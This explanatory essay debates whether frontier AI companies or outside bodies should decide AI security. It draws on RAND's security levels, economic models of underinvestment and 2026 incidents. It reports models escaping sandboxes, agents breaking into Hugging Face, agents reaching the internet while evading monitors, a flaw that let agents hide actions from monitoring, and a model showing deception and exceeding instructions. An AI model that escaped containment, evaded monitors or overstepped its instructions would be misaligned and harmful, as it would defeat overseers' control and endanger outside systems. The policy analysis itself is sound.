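# Can AI companies weigh the public interest when they alone decide on security? The case for external governance

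## What AI security decisions are and who makes them

AI security means protecting AI models and the systems around them from theft, tampering and misuse. It includes keeping a model under test from reaching computers outside the test. Most of this work falls to frontier developers, the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build models at or near the highest level of capability. Their security decisions are choices about how much risk to accept, which protective measures to use, and when to disclose a failure.

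The companies make most of these decisions on their own, although much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people. If someone used a stolen model to take down a hospital's network, the hospital would have had no say in how well the developer protected that model. Researchers, legislators and some of the companies therefore debate whether companies should continue to make these decisions alone.

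### Weights, theft and containment

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which encode nearly all of the model's abilities. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to their theft, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND's first reason for concern is the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids this cost. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be deducible from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

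A developer that serves its model over the internet can block harmful requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy of the weights, and whoever holds the copy can remove the safeguards added in training. The developer cannot undo the theft, because the holder can make more copies and the developer cannot delete them from other people's computers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The developer therefore has to protect the weights before any theft, often before anyone knows how dangerous the model will be.

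AI security involves containment, which means keeping the model from getting out, as well as preventing people from stealing it. Developers test models on tasks such as breaking into a practice network, and they run these tests in an isolated environment, or sandbox, so that the model cannot act on outside systems. This isolation can fail. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher who was in a park (Scorah and Petras, 2026, *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*).

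### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, to give companies and governments a common vocabulary. It defined each level by the attacker that level should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
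| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
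| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the top level of its security scale, impossible to achieve at the time, and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) sets out a first version of the requirements for SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to the know-how behind the models, which is harder to protect because some of it can be passed on in a short conversation.

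RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on the upper levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. The scale also covers only the theft of weights, so a company could rank high on it and still contain its models badly.

### Five decisions, and who is on each side of them

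Most AI security decisions are smaller and more technical than the choice of whether to release a model, and outsiders seldom hear of them. The five decisions below come up at any frontier developer, though the job titles of the people who make them vary from company to company.

- How many employees can reach the weights? Heads of research and security usually set the rule. Every additional person is someone an attacker could bribe, extort or impersonate. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number cut to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The outsiders with a stake are the people a thief could later attack with the stolen model.
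- Does a test environment have any route to the internet? The researchers who build the test decide, together with the engineers who run the network. The risk falls on the owners of every system the model could reach, who do not know that a test is under way.
- Which contractors get access? Security and purchasing managers decide, and executives step in for large partners. RAND lists vendors and suppliers among the routes an attacker can take. A weak contractor exposes the developer's customers, and through a leaked model it exposes people who have never dealt with either firm.
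- How much delay is stronger protection worth? This one goes to the chief executive and other senior leaders, because the price is slower research and later products. RAND warns that SL4 demands much larger sacrifices of productivity than the levels below it, and that some SL5 measures could take years. The public carries the added risk if the company hurries. If it waits, customers go without a useful product for longer, which is a real loss too.
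- When does the company notify a victim? Executives and lawyers decide, within whatever reporting duties the law now sets. Until they do, the organisation under attack may not know that it has a hole to close or customers of its own to warn.

AI companies have published some information about who makes their safety and security decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. These published policies state which safeguards a developer will add as its models grow more capable. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on whether a product is safe and secure to the chief scientist. At Meta, a leadership team approves releases, and at Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. OpenAI submits its evidence to an internal Safety Advisory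 Group. Several frameworks say the company may consult outside experts, but only as advisers. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims" to share information with governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, and that it "may" consider telling other organisations, wording that lets the company decide when to disclose.

RAND sees a good reason to keep much of this decision-making inside companies. Security teams hold information they cannot responsibly publish, and a full account of a company's defences would help attackers. But RAND warns that when a company's responsibility extends beyond its own finances, one security team's idiosyncratic view can have effects far outside the firm.

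### Acceptable risk and the choice of measures

All five decisions raise the questions of how much risk is acceptable and which measures will hold the risk to that level. Participants in the debate often treat these as one question, but they call for different kinds of knowledge. The people who run the data centre are well placed to judge whether a hardware limit on outgoing data would stop a theft, because that is an engineering question. But skill in network security does not settle whether the public should live with a one-in-a-hundred chance of that theft, because that depends on what people may impose on one another.

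RAND's scale matches security measures to the attackers they can stop, but RAND points out that it does not determine which level a given model needs, so someone has to choose. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR compared, recommended security in line with SL2 for a model that crosses its first threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By RAND's definitions, SL2 stops opportunistic professionals but does not cover crime syndicates, insiders or states. A company that stops at SL2 for such a model therefore accepts the risk that one of these attackers will steal it. That may be sensible, but it is a judgement about risk to the public, even though it appears in a table of security measures.

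Rules can also separate how much protection is required from how a company provides it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, distinguish prescriptive security requirements from outcome-based ones. A prescriptive rule might require a developer to encrypt its weights. An outcome-based rule might require that the weights withstand an attack by a crime syndicate, so that an outside body sets the acceptable risk and the developer works out the engineering. A person can therefore believe that companies know best how to protect a model and still think they should not decide how much protection is enough.

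The separation is not perfect, since the cost of a measure affects how much safety is worth buying. Meta's framework promises to protect its highest-risk models from theft to the extent that this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The second condition makes the public's level of risk depend partly on what Meta considers affordable.

### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

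On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its decision not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Defenders could use that ability to repair software, but attackers could use it to break in.

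The steps leading up to the announcement took place inside Anthropic. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting its own staff use the model widely. Staff use began on 24 February. Testing then revealed the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic decided to limit access to selected partners. Outside testers, including government bodies, also examined the model, but Anthropic incorporated their findings into its own assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, makes what the company calls the "ultimate determination" of how a new model changes its published risk analysis. According to a footnote, the decision to withhold Mythos did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety framework, so the company restricted the model more than its written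 rules required.

Anthropic also chose who would get access. *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits to look for flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

Many observers thought the choice was right. The software developer Simon Willison said so in the title of his post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Others were troubled by how the choice was made. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a commentary from later that month, said the public was "relieved—rather than protected". It argued that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back, and that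 the next developer might release a model with the same abilities at once. Even the European Union's AI Act, which obliges companies to reduce such risks, does not specify by how much, so the company decides what risk is acceptable as well as how to stay within it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) likewise called the restraint responsible but voluntary. Scorah and Petras found the warning to industry "laudable" but objected that Anthropic had invited large technology firms and no labour union or civil society group.

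In the same system card, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the industry seemed on course to build far more powerful systems without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety across all developers, and it did not claim that its own restraint was enough.

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Mythos and a newer model, Fable 5, and imposed export controls that led the company to switch both off entirely. Governments can evidently intervene, so one part of Just Security's complaint, that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos, is out of date. But this was an emergency measure that began when Amazon took a concern to officials it could reach, and it gave no one outside Anthropic a regular part in the five decisions listed above.

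Those decisions still mattered even though the model was not on sale. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that staff can misuse an unreleased model and that it can leak to adversaries. Just Security noted that, within weeks of the April announcement, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. The public could debate Anthropic's decision to withhold the model because the company had announced it, but had less visibility into the decisions about who could access the model and how well Anthropic guarded it.

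People who agree that Anthropic chose well in April can still disagree about whether Anthropic should have made the choice. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* drew that distinction in a related dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its models, where the limits being sensible did not settle who should set them. For AI security, the question is whether the company that knows a model best should also make the final decision about how much risk other people bear from it, or whether someone the company does not control should.

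## The case for leaving security decisions to companies

People who would leave security decisions to AI companies argue that developers already have good reason to protect their models, and that their engineers know best how to do it. They add that attacks and models change faster than governments can write rules, and that uniform requirements would burden small firms and might help foreign rivals. Few people defend the whole position, and several analysts who make one of these arguments well also want governments to do more.

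### The company's stake in its own weights

The theft of a model's weights hurts the company that trained it. The company recovers the cost of training by charging for access to the model, while a thief avoids that cost. The company also loses part of its lead and may lose customers who hear of the theft. It therefore has a reason to buy protection without a regulator ordering it to. Mitch and colleagues, who compared ways of governing AI security for RAND, report this argument against government intervention but do not endorse it. They also regard the companies' safety frameworks as a step towards shared norms, even though the promises in them are not legally binding.

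A company has more to lose from the theft of a model as training gets more expensive. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expected that single training runs would before long cost more than Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars. He also thinks model weights are practical to protect. A model with a trillion parameters fills a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to the file, even among researchers. A data centre can therefore limit how fast data leaves the building while staff go on using the model.

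Customers can also give companies a reason to invest in security. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) divide the uses of AI into business, government, consumer and internal. They expect business and government buyers to be more averse to risk, so a developer that depends on banks and ministries would have to protect its systems well to keep those customers.

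They expect less pressure from consumers, who often cannot tell how secure a product is, and they warn that governments will struggle to manage the risks of models that companies use internally. Brundage adds that if the public never learns of a breach, users and national security may suffer while the company faces no consequences.

Self-interest also gives developers a stronger reason to prevent theft of their models than to contain them. If a model escapes a test and breaks into another firm's computers, its developer still has the weights. The developer's loss depends on whether the victim finds out and how customers and courts respond.

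### What the engineers know

A security measure has to fit the work it protects, and the people who do that work know most about it. Researchers at a frontier developer constantly run new code and connect models to new tools. Blocking all of this would stop the research, so whoever sets the rules has to know which connections are dangerous. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* calls this research infrastructure a "unique security challenge".

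OpenAI's response to a failure in July 2026 shows how much inside knowledge security work can require. During a test of hacking ability, its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then reviewed the research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The company also built a new monitoring system, which an inspector without access to the model's internals could not have designed. Its detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

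Brundage adds that some standard tools of high security do not suit AI companies. For example, requiring everyone to hold a government security clearance would exclude many of the non-citizens these companies depend on.

Companies that hold this view may still accept outside help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary testing by American and British government bodies, credits them with materially improving the company's security, and encourages other developers to arrange similar testing. Under this kind of arrangement, the company still decides what to do about the weaknesses that outsiders find.

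But insiders can miss serious problems. After Claude models acted without authorisation during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe. Outsiders have also found flaws when given access. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot review. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Part of what outsiders lack is access, which the company can grant or refuse.

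A company's expertise also does not determine where it will use the protection it has. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards then on its public products would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It had not applied its monitoring to every research run that used tools. OpenAI evidently knew how to build relevant protection but had judged some internal work safe enough without it.

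### Attacks that change faster than rules

Attackers may change their methods before a government can study a problem, consult, publish a security rule and bring it into effect, while a company can change its defences the same week. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. By 18 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including in everyday internal work.

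Another example came in September, when OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise revealed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so no rule written that summer could have required OpenAI to replace its copy.

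Independent analysts share the worry about pace. Gertz and Kilcrease write that "rigid rules are unlikely to be effective" because the technology develops so quickly. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security firm Sublime Security, said he expected "messiness" to continue as models change. Mitch and colleagues argued in 2025 that regulators of nuclear power can study past failures, but that there was little precedent to show how a security lapse at an AI company could cause great harm to society.

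These are good reasons not to write a rule that names particular software, but they are weaker against a rule that sets the outcome and leaves the method to the company. Gertz and Kilcrease still want companies to disclose certain severe risks to the government, and they want legislation that settles in advance who is liable for harm. Rules that companies write for themselves also become outdated. In August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

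### Small firms and foreign rivals

Brundage argues that the main drawback of security in AI is delay. If fewer employees can access the weights, some can contribute less, and if teams keep information from one another, fewer people work on each problem. In early 2025, he judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He thought the leaders were somewhat further ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek than some commentators believed, but that this could change quickly. In his view, a measure that halved the speed of research or drove researchers to a rival would be "simply untenable" for the company. He calls companies "rightly, cost-conscious" and expects them to tighten security gradually.

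Mitch and colleagues argue that a uniform requirement could make matters worse in two ways. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so strict standards might keep new firms out of the market. American rules would also slow American developers, while Chinese competitors might not face rules as strict. If a less careful developer then took the lead, the public could be less protected than before.

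Companies have used this reasoning themselves. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing competition, since one developer's pause does not stop the others, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was urgent to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI.

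US officials have been partly sympathetic to leaving these decisions to companies. The Trump administration has promoted independent evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official stressed that the company had informed the government "voluntarily". But in June the administration had ordered Anthropic to take down two models, so it does not leave every decision to the developer.

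A fairly simple way to address the worry about small firms is to apply strict rules only to developers of high-risk models. Mitch and colleagues call this proportionality, and the government-run scheme they sketch sorts developers into tiers by risk. Foreign competition is harder to address because a domestic rule does not bind a foreign company. But poor security can also help foreign rivals, since a state that steals a model's weights gets the model without having to develop its own.

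This argument is also in tension with the one from self-interest, which holds that theft is so costly that a company will buy enough protection unprompted. If competition stops a company from doing so, its interest in protecting its weights is not enough. Brundage accepts that companies working alone cannot afford to keep out the most capable states, and he wants governments to help pay for research that would make strong security cheaper.

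### What companies gave up in 2026

The best evidence for trusting companies is that they repeatedly accepted delays for security in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and delayed parts of Astra's development. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, along with training in higher-risk environments. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for eleven days. The same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

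OpenAI wrote that these steps brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what it monitored. For a company whose rivals are only months behind, two weeks is a noticeable part of its lead. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. That is an awkward time to delay a product, and OpenAI had meant GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged "a trade-off".

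Starting in early April, Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and let that work take priority over research where necessary, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*.

The pauses were only partial, however. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

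### Before or after harm

| Step | What prompted it | What came before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest run | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services | OpenAI put its own new security requirements in place, then restarted the large run on 28 August |
| OpenAI delays Astra | Early evidence that the model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and judged them sufficient on 1 September |
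| Anthropic suspends outside cyber tests and higher-risk training | Claude models had reached outside systems during tests | Anthropic added new safeguards and had resumed most training by 31 August |
| OpenAI pauses training for eleven days | A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | OpenAI attacked its own defences, repaired the flaws it found and resumed on 1 October |
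| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests showed more deception and a tendency to exceed its instructions | The model did not meet OpenAI's standard for release |

The three pauses in the table followed failures of containment, though OpenAI said it had contained the September incident, and the reports of it mention no harm to outsiders. OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found in testing. But the earlier break-in also contributed to Astra's delay. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening its safeguards, and it used what it had learned from the break-in to prepare Astra.

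The precautionary steps mostly concerned products that customers were about to use, while the reactive ones concerned training and testing inside the company. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar when it releases a model to users. Gertz and Kilcrease would predict this difference, because buyers can reward a safe product but have little influence over an internal test. The pattern suggests that companies are more cautious when customers will see the result, although two OpenAI releases are a small sample and part of Astra's delay affected internal work.

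In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the July break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

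### Who could check the decision to resume

In each case the company set the conditions for going ahead and then decided whether it had met them. Its standards may have been high, but nobody else had to agree. In September, OpenAI's agents found ways to escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording leaves open whether there were routes that took more effort, which might matter to people who rely on internet-connected services such as hospitals. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so outsiders had no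 chance to object beforehand.

Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning after building a new classifier, a program that flags suspicious behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others needed a newer version of the classifier. The post was unclear about the outside tests. Reuters reported that Anthropic had resumed them, while Gizmodo wrote that the post did not say when the pause would end.

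The two companies also disagreed in public about when a pause is necessary. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The companies' models and safeguards differ, so both may have been right, but outsiders had no common standard for comparing the two judgements.

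The review by METR and Redwood Research is the closest thing to an outside check on OpenAI's pauses, but it was limited. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI had finished expanding it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI later told the researchers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Companies have a reason to limit access, because they fear that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor.

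Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, and in November it said the company had still not answered its detailed questions about security incidents. tbreak reports that Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's announcement of the August pause "the case for safety by press release". OpenAI published a good deal about its failures and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were good enough before training started again.

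### Which public interests companies can protect

Company discretion works best where the company and the public want the same thing. Both want to keep ordinary criminals away from model weights and to fix a newly discovered flaw within days. Customers benefit from careful product releases, and everyone benefits when a company reports a flaw in software as common as Brotli. The public also benefits from using the technology. Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have argued that the future will be safer if many people share the power of AI, and they compare AI safeguards to the roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made driving safer. The comparison supports their case for wide access, but legislatures wrote the seat belt and traffic laws.

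The argument for leaving security decisions to companies depends on two further assumptions when it is applied to people who are not customers, such as the owners of systems a model might reach. The first is that a company that harms them will lose business, face legal claims or damage its reputation, which is unlikely if it can conceal the harm. The second is that a company will pay for their safety when its rivals do not.

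Mitch and colleagues rate self-regulation, even with voluntary help from government, low on security and compliance but best at avoiding burdens on industry. The ratings are judgements informed by interviews and the record of other industries, not measurements of how AI companies perform. They also think the right choice depends on how dangerous AI will become. Someone who expects moderate harm can reasonably accept uneven security in return for faster progress. But if a stolen or escaped model could cause a catastrophe, a company's assurance is not enough, because a pause that begins after the catastrophe would come too late.

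## The case that companies cannot fully account for the public

People who want outside control of AI security argue that a company bears only part of the harm from a security failure, and so has too little reason to prevent one. They also argue that it lacks information about its attackers and the people a failure would hurt. Finally, they argue that even a careful and well-informed company has no right to decide how much danger strangers should live with.

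These arguments from incentives, information and authority need different evidence. A company required by law to pay for every loss could still not know which foreign spies were watching its data centre, and an intelligence briefing would not give it a public mandate.

### What a company would spend for its own sake

Economists worked on the incentive problem long before frontier AI existed. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information if it cares only about its own money. Their model has three main quantities:

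- L is the company's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks.
- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no protection.
- z is the amount the company spends on added protection.

A curve, S, gives the probability of a breach that remains after the company has spent z. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers this probability, that each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The company's net benefit is the fall in its expected loss minus what it spends:

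(v − S) × L − z

The company does best if it keeps spending until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The model needs a specific curve to produce numbers. One of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb consider is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how effectively spending reduces risk. In an invented example, a developer is certain to face an attempt to steal its weights, the attempt has a 50% chance of success (v = 0.5), and a is 0.1 for each $1m spent. The first $10m halves the risk to 25%, while the next $10m lowers it only to about 17%.

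Suppose the theft would cost the company $1bn. Its expected loss after spending z is vL/(az + 1), and one more $1m reduces that loss by about avL/(az + 1)² million dollars. The company should stop when this saving has fallen to $1m, which happens when

(az + 1)² = avL, so that z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

With money in millions of dollars, avL is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50, and its square root is about 7.07. The best spending is therefore (7.07 − 1)/0.1, or about $61m, and the remaining risk is 0.5/7.07, or 7.1%. Lowering the risk further would cost the company more than it saved.

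### Adding everyone else's losses

The original model leaves out externalities, the costs of a decision that fall on people who had no part in it. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added them in 2015. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a review of the model, explains that the revised version adds the losses of all other organisations and individuals to the company's private loss, then uses this total social loss to calculate the best level of spending for society.

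If the theft in the example cost the company $1bn and other people $9bn, the total loss would be $10bn. The same formula would then give avL = 500, whose square root is about 22.4.

| | Company counts its own $1bn | Company counts the full $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending | $61m | $214m |
| Remaining risk of theft | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Expected loss to the company | $71m | $22m |
| Expected loss to everyone else | $636m | $201m |
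| Spending plus all expected losses | $768m | $437m |

If the company raised its spending from $61m to $214m, it would pay $153m more and save itself only about $48m, while other people would gain about $435m. The company would be roughly $105m worse off, so a company can underspend without being careless or mistaken. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, calls this "rational underinvestment".

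The $9bn figure is invented and nobody has measured the real one, but the kinds of loss are fairly clear. Besides the misuse of stolen copies, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists losses to whole countries: a rival state that stole the weights could erase years of another country's technological lead, and the race between countries might become more dangerous. The developer would bear some of these losses, but other people would bear most of them.

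The formula also implies that, with these figures, a company would add no protection if its own loss were $20m or less. This matters for containment because a developer still has the weights after a model escapes. If it expected the damage to its own business to stay under $20m, it would spend nothing more on isolation, however much the owners of those computers stood to lose. The threat of a lawsuit could raise the company's expected loss if the victims could prove their case and the company could pay.

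Customers can also narrow the gap. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the provider can profit from making one. Competition among the customers generally leads to more investment in safety. In the invented example, if customers bore $3bn of the outside losses and paid enough extra for the developer to treat that $3bn as its own, the developer would spend about $131m and reduce the risk to 3.5%.

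That is a large improvement, but it depends on the victims being customers. A hospital that has never bought anything from the developer cannot offer it a higher fee. The main model also has a single AI provider, so it does not cover races between several developers.

### How much depends on the curve

The two spending figures, $61m and $214m, depend on one assumed curve relating spending to risk. Gordon and Loeb also consider a steeper curve, S = v^(az+1), on which risk falls faster as spending rises. With the same inputs, the company would spend about $51m and leave a 1.4% risk, while the best spending for everyone would be about $84m, leaving a 0.14% risk. The spending gap shrinks from $153m to $33m, but the company now leaves ten times the risk the public would want, compared with about three times on the gradual curve.

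For every curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a larger loss justifies more security spending once any spending is worthwhile. A company that counts only part of the loss will therefore spend too little, but calculating the shortfall from the model requires evidence about real attacks. Willemson writes in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that there is no reason to assume either family of curves matches any real case.

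Willemson also disproved a popular rule drawn from the model, that a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without added protection. Gordon and Loeb found that this limit held for both of their curves, and later mathematicians showed that it holds for many others. But Willemson built a curve that satisfies the original assumptions and makes it worth spending up to 50%. When he loosened one technical condition, the figure rose close to 100%. So a developer cannot defend a small security budget by pointing to the 37% rule.

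Companies may underspend most where the attacker is strongest. Suppose the steeper curve holds and a leading state's hackers would succeed 99% of the time. A company with $1bn at stake would spend nothing, because the first dollars barely change the odds. With $10bn at stake, it would be worth spending about $2.3bn to cut the risk to 10%. These figures are invented too, but they show how a company could sensibly decide not to defend against an attacker that the public would pay a great deal to stop.

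Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume the decision-maker treats a 1% chance of losing $1bn as equal to a certain loss of $10m. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, and Gordon and Loeb note that such caution raises the optimal level of spending. The $10bn calculation therefore probably understates what the public would want for catastrophic harm.

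The same arithmetic also shows that a gap in incentives is not enough to justify a regulator. Suppose an official believes the gradual curve and orders the company to spend $214m, when the steeper curve is right. The order almost eliminates the risk, but the total cost to society is $214m. Left alone, the company would have spent $51m and left $144m in expected losses, for a total of $195m, so the order makes people slightly worse off. If the official instead believed the steeper curve when the gradual one was right, and ordered only $84m, the total would be $614m, which is still better than the $768m that would result from the company's own choice.

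An outcome-based rule sets the acceptable risk and lets the company decide how much to spend to meet it. This avoids part of the problem, but someone still has to check that the company has complied.

### Falling behind

So far the example has counted only the money spent on security itself. At a frontier developer, security may cost more than that, because stronger protection slows research while rivals keep going. If every $1m spent on security also cost the company $1m in lost business, it would stop spending at $40m instead of $61m and accept a 10% risk. Much of that lost business is not a real cost to the public, since the sales may simply go to another developer. If all developers tightened their security together, most of this extra cost would disappear.

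AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, applies this reasoning to SL5, RAND's security level for withstanding attacks by the most capable states. If only one company adopted SL5, it would become less competitive, except perhaps as a supplier to the US government, so companies do not plan to adopt it. SL5 would also take a couple of years to put in place, so a company would have to start before it needed the protection. The blog says it bases its view of these burdens on conversations with security specialists, not on detailed figures.

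The companies' own policies are stronger evidence. AI Lab Watch collected clauses in which developers made their safeguards depend on what other developers do. Google DeepMind wrote that adopting its safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but promised to acknowledge the change publicly and to remain more protective than that developer. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its policy that in a similar situation it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

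Anthropic's reason for this clause was that if a rival has already released a dangerous model, one more developer with weaker safeguards adds only a little risk. That may be true for each company individually, but if every developer reasons this way, they can all end up with less protection than any of them would have chosen for the whole industry. AI Lab Watch asks companies to publish the level of security they would adopt if they had no competitors. The difference between that level and their actual security would directly measure how much protection competition removes.

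The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that a developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

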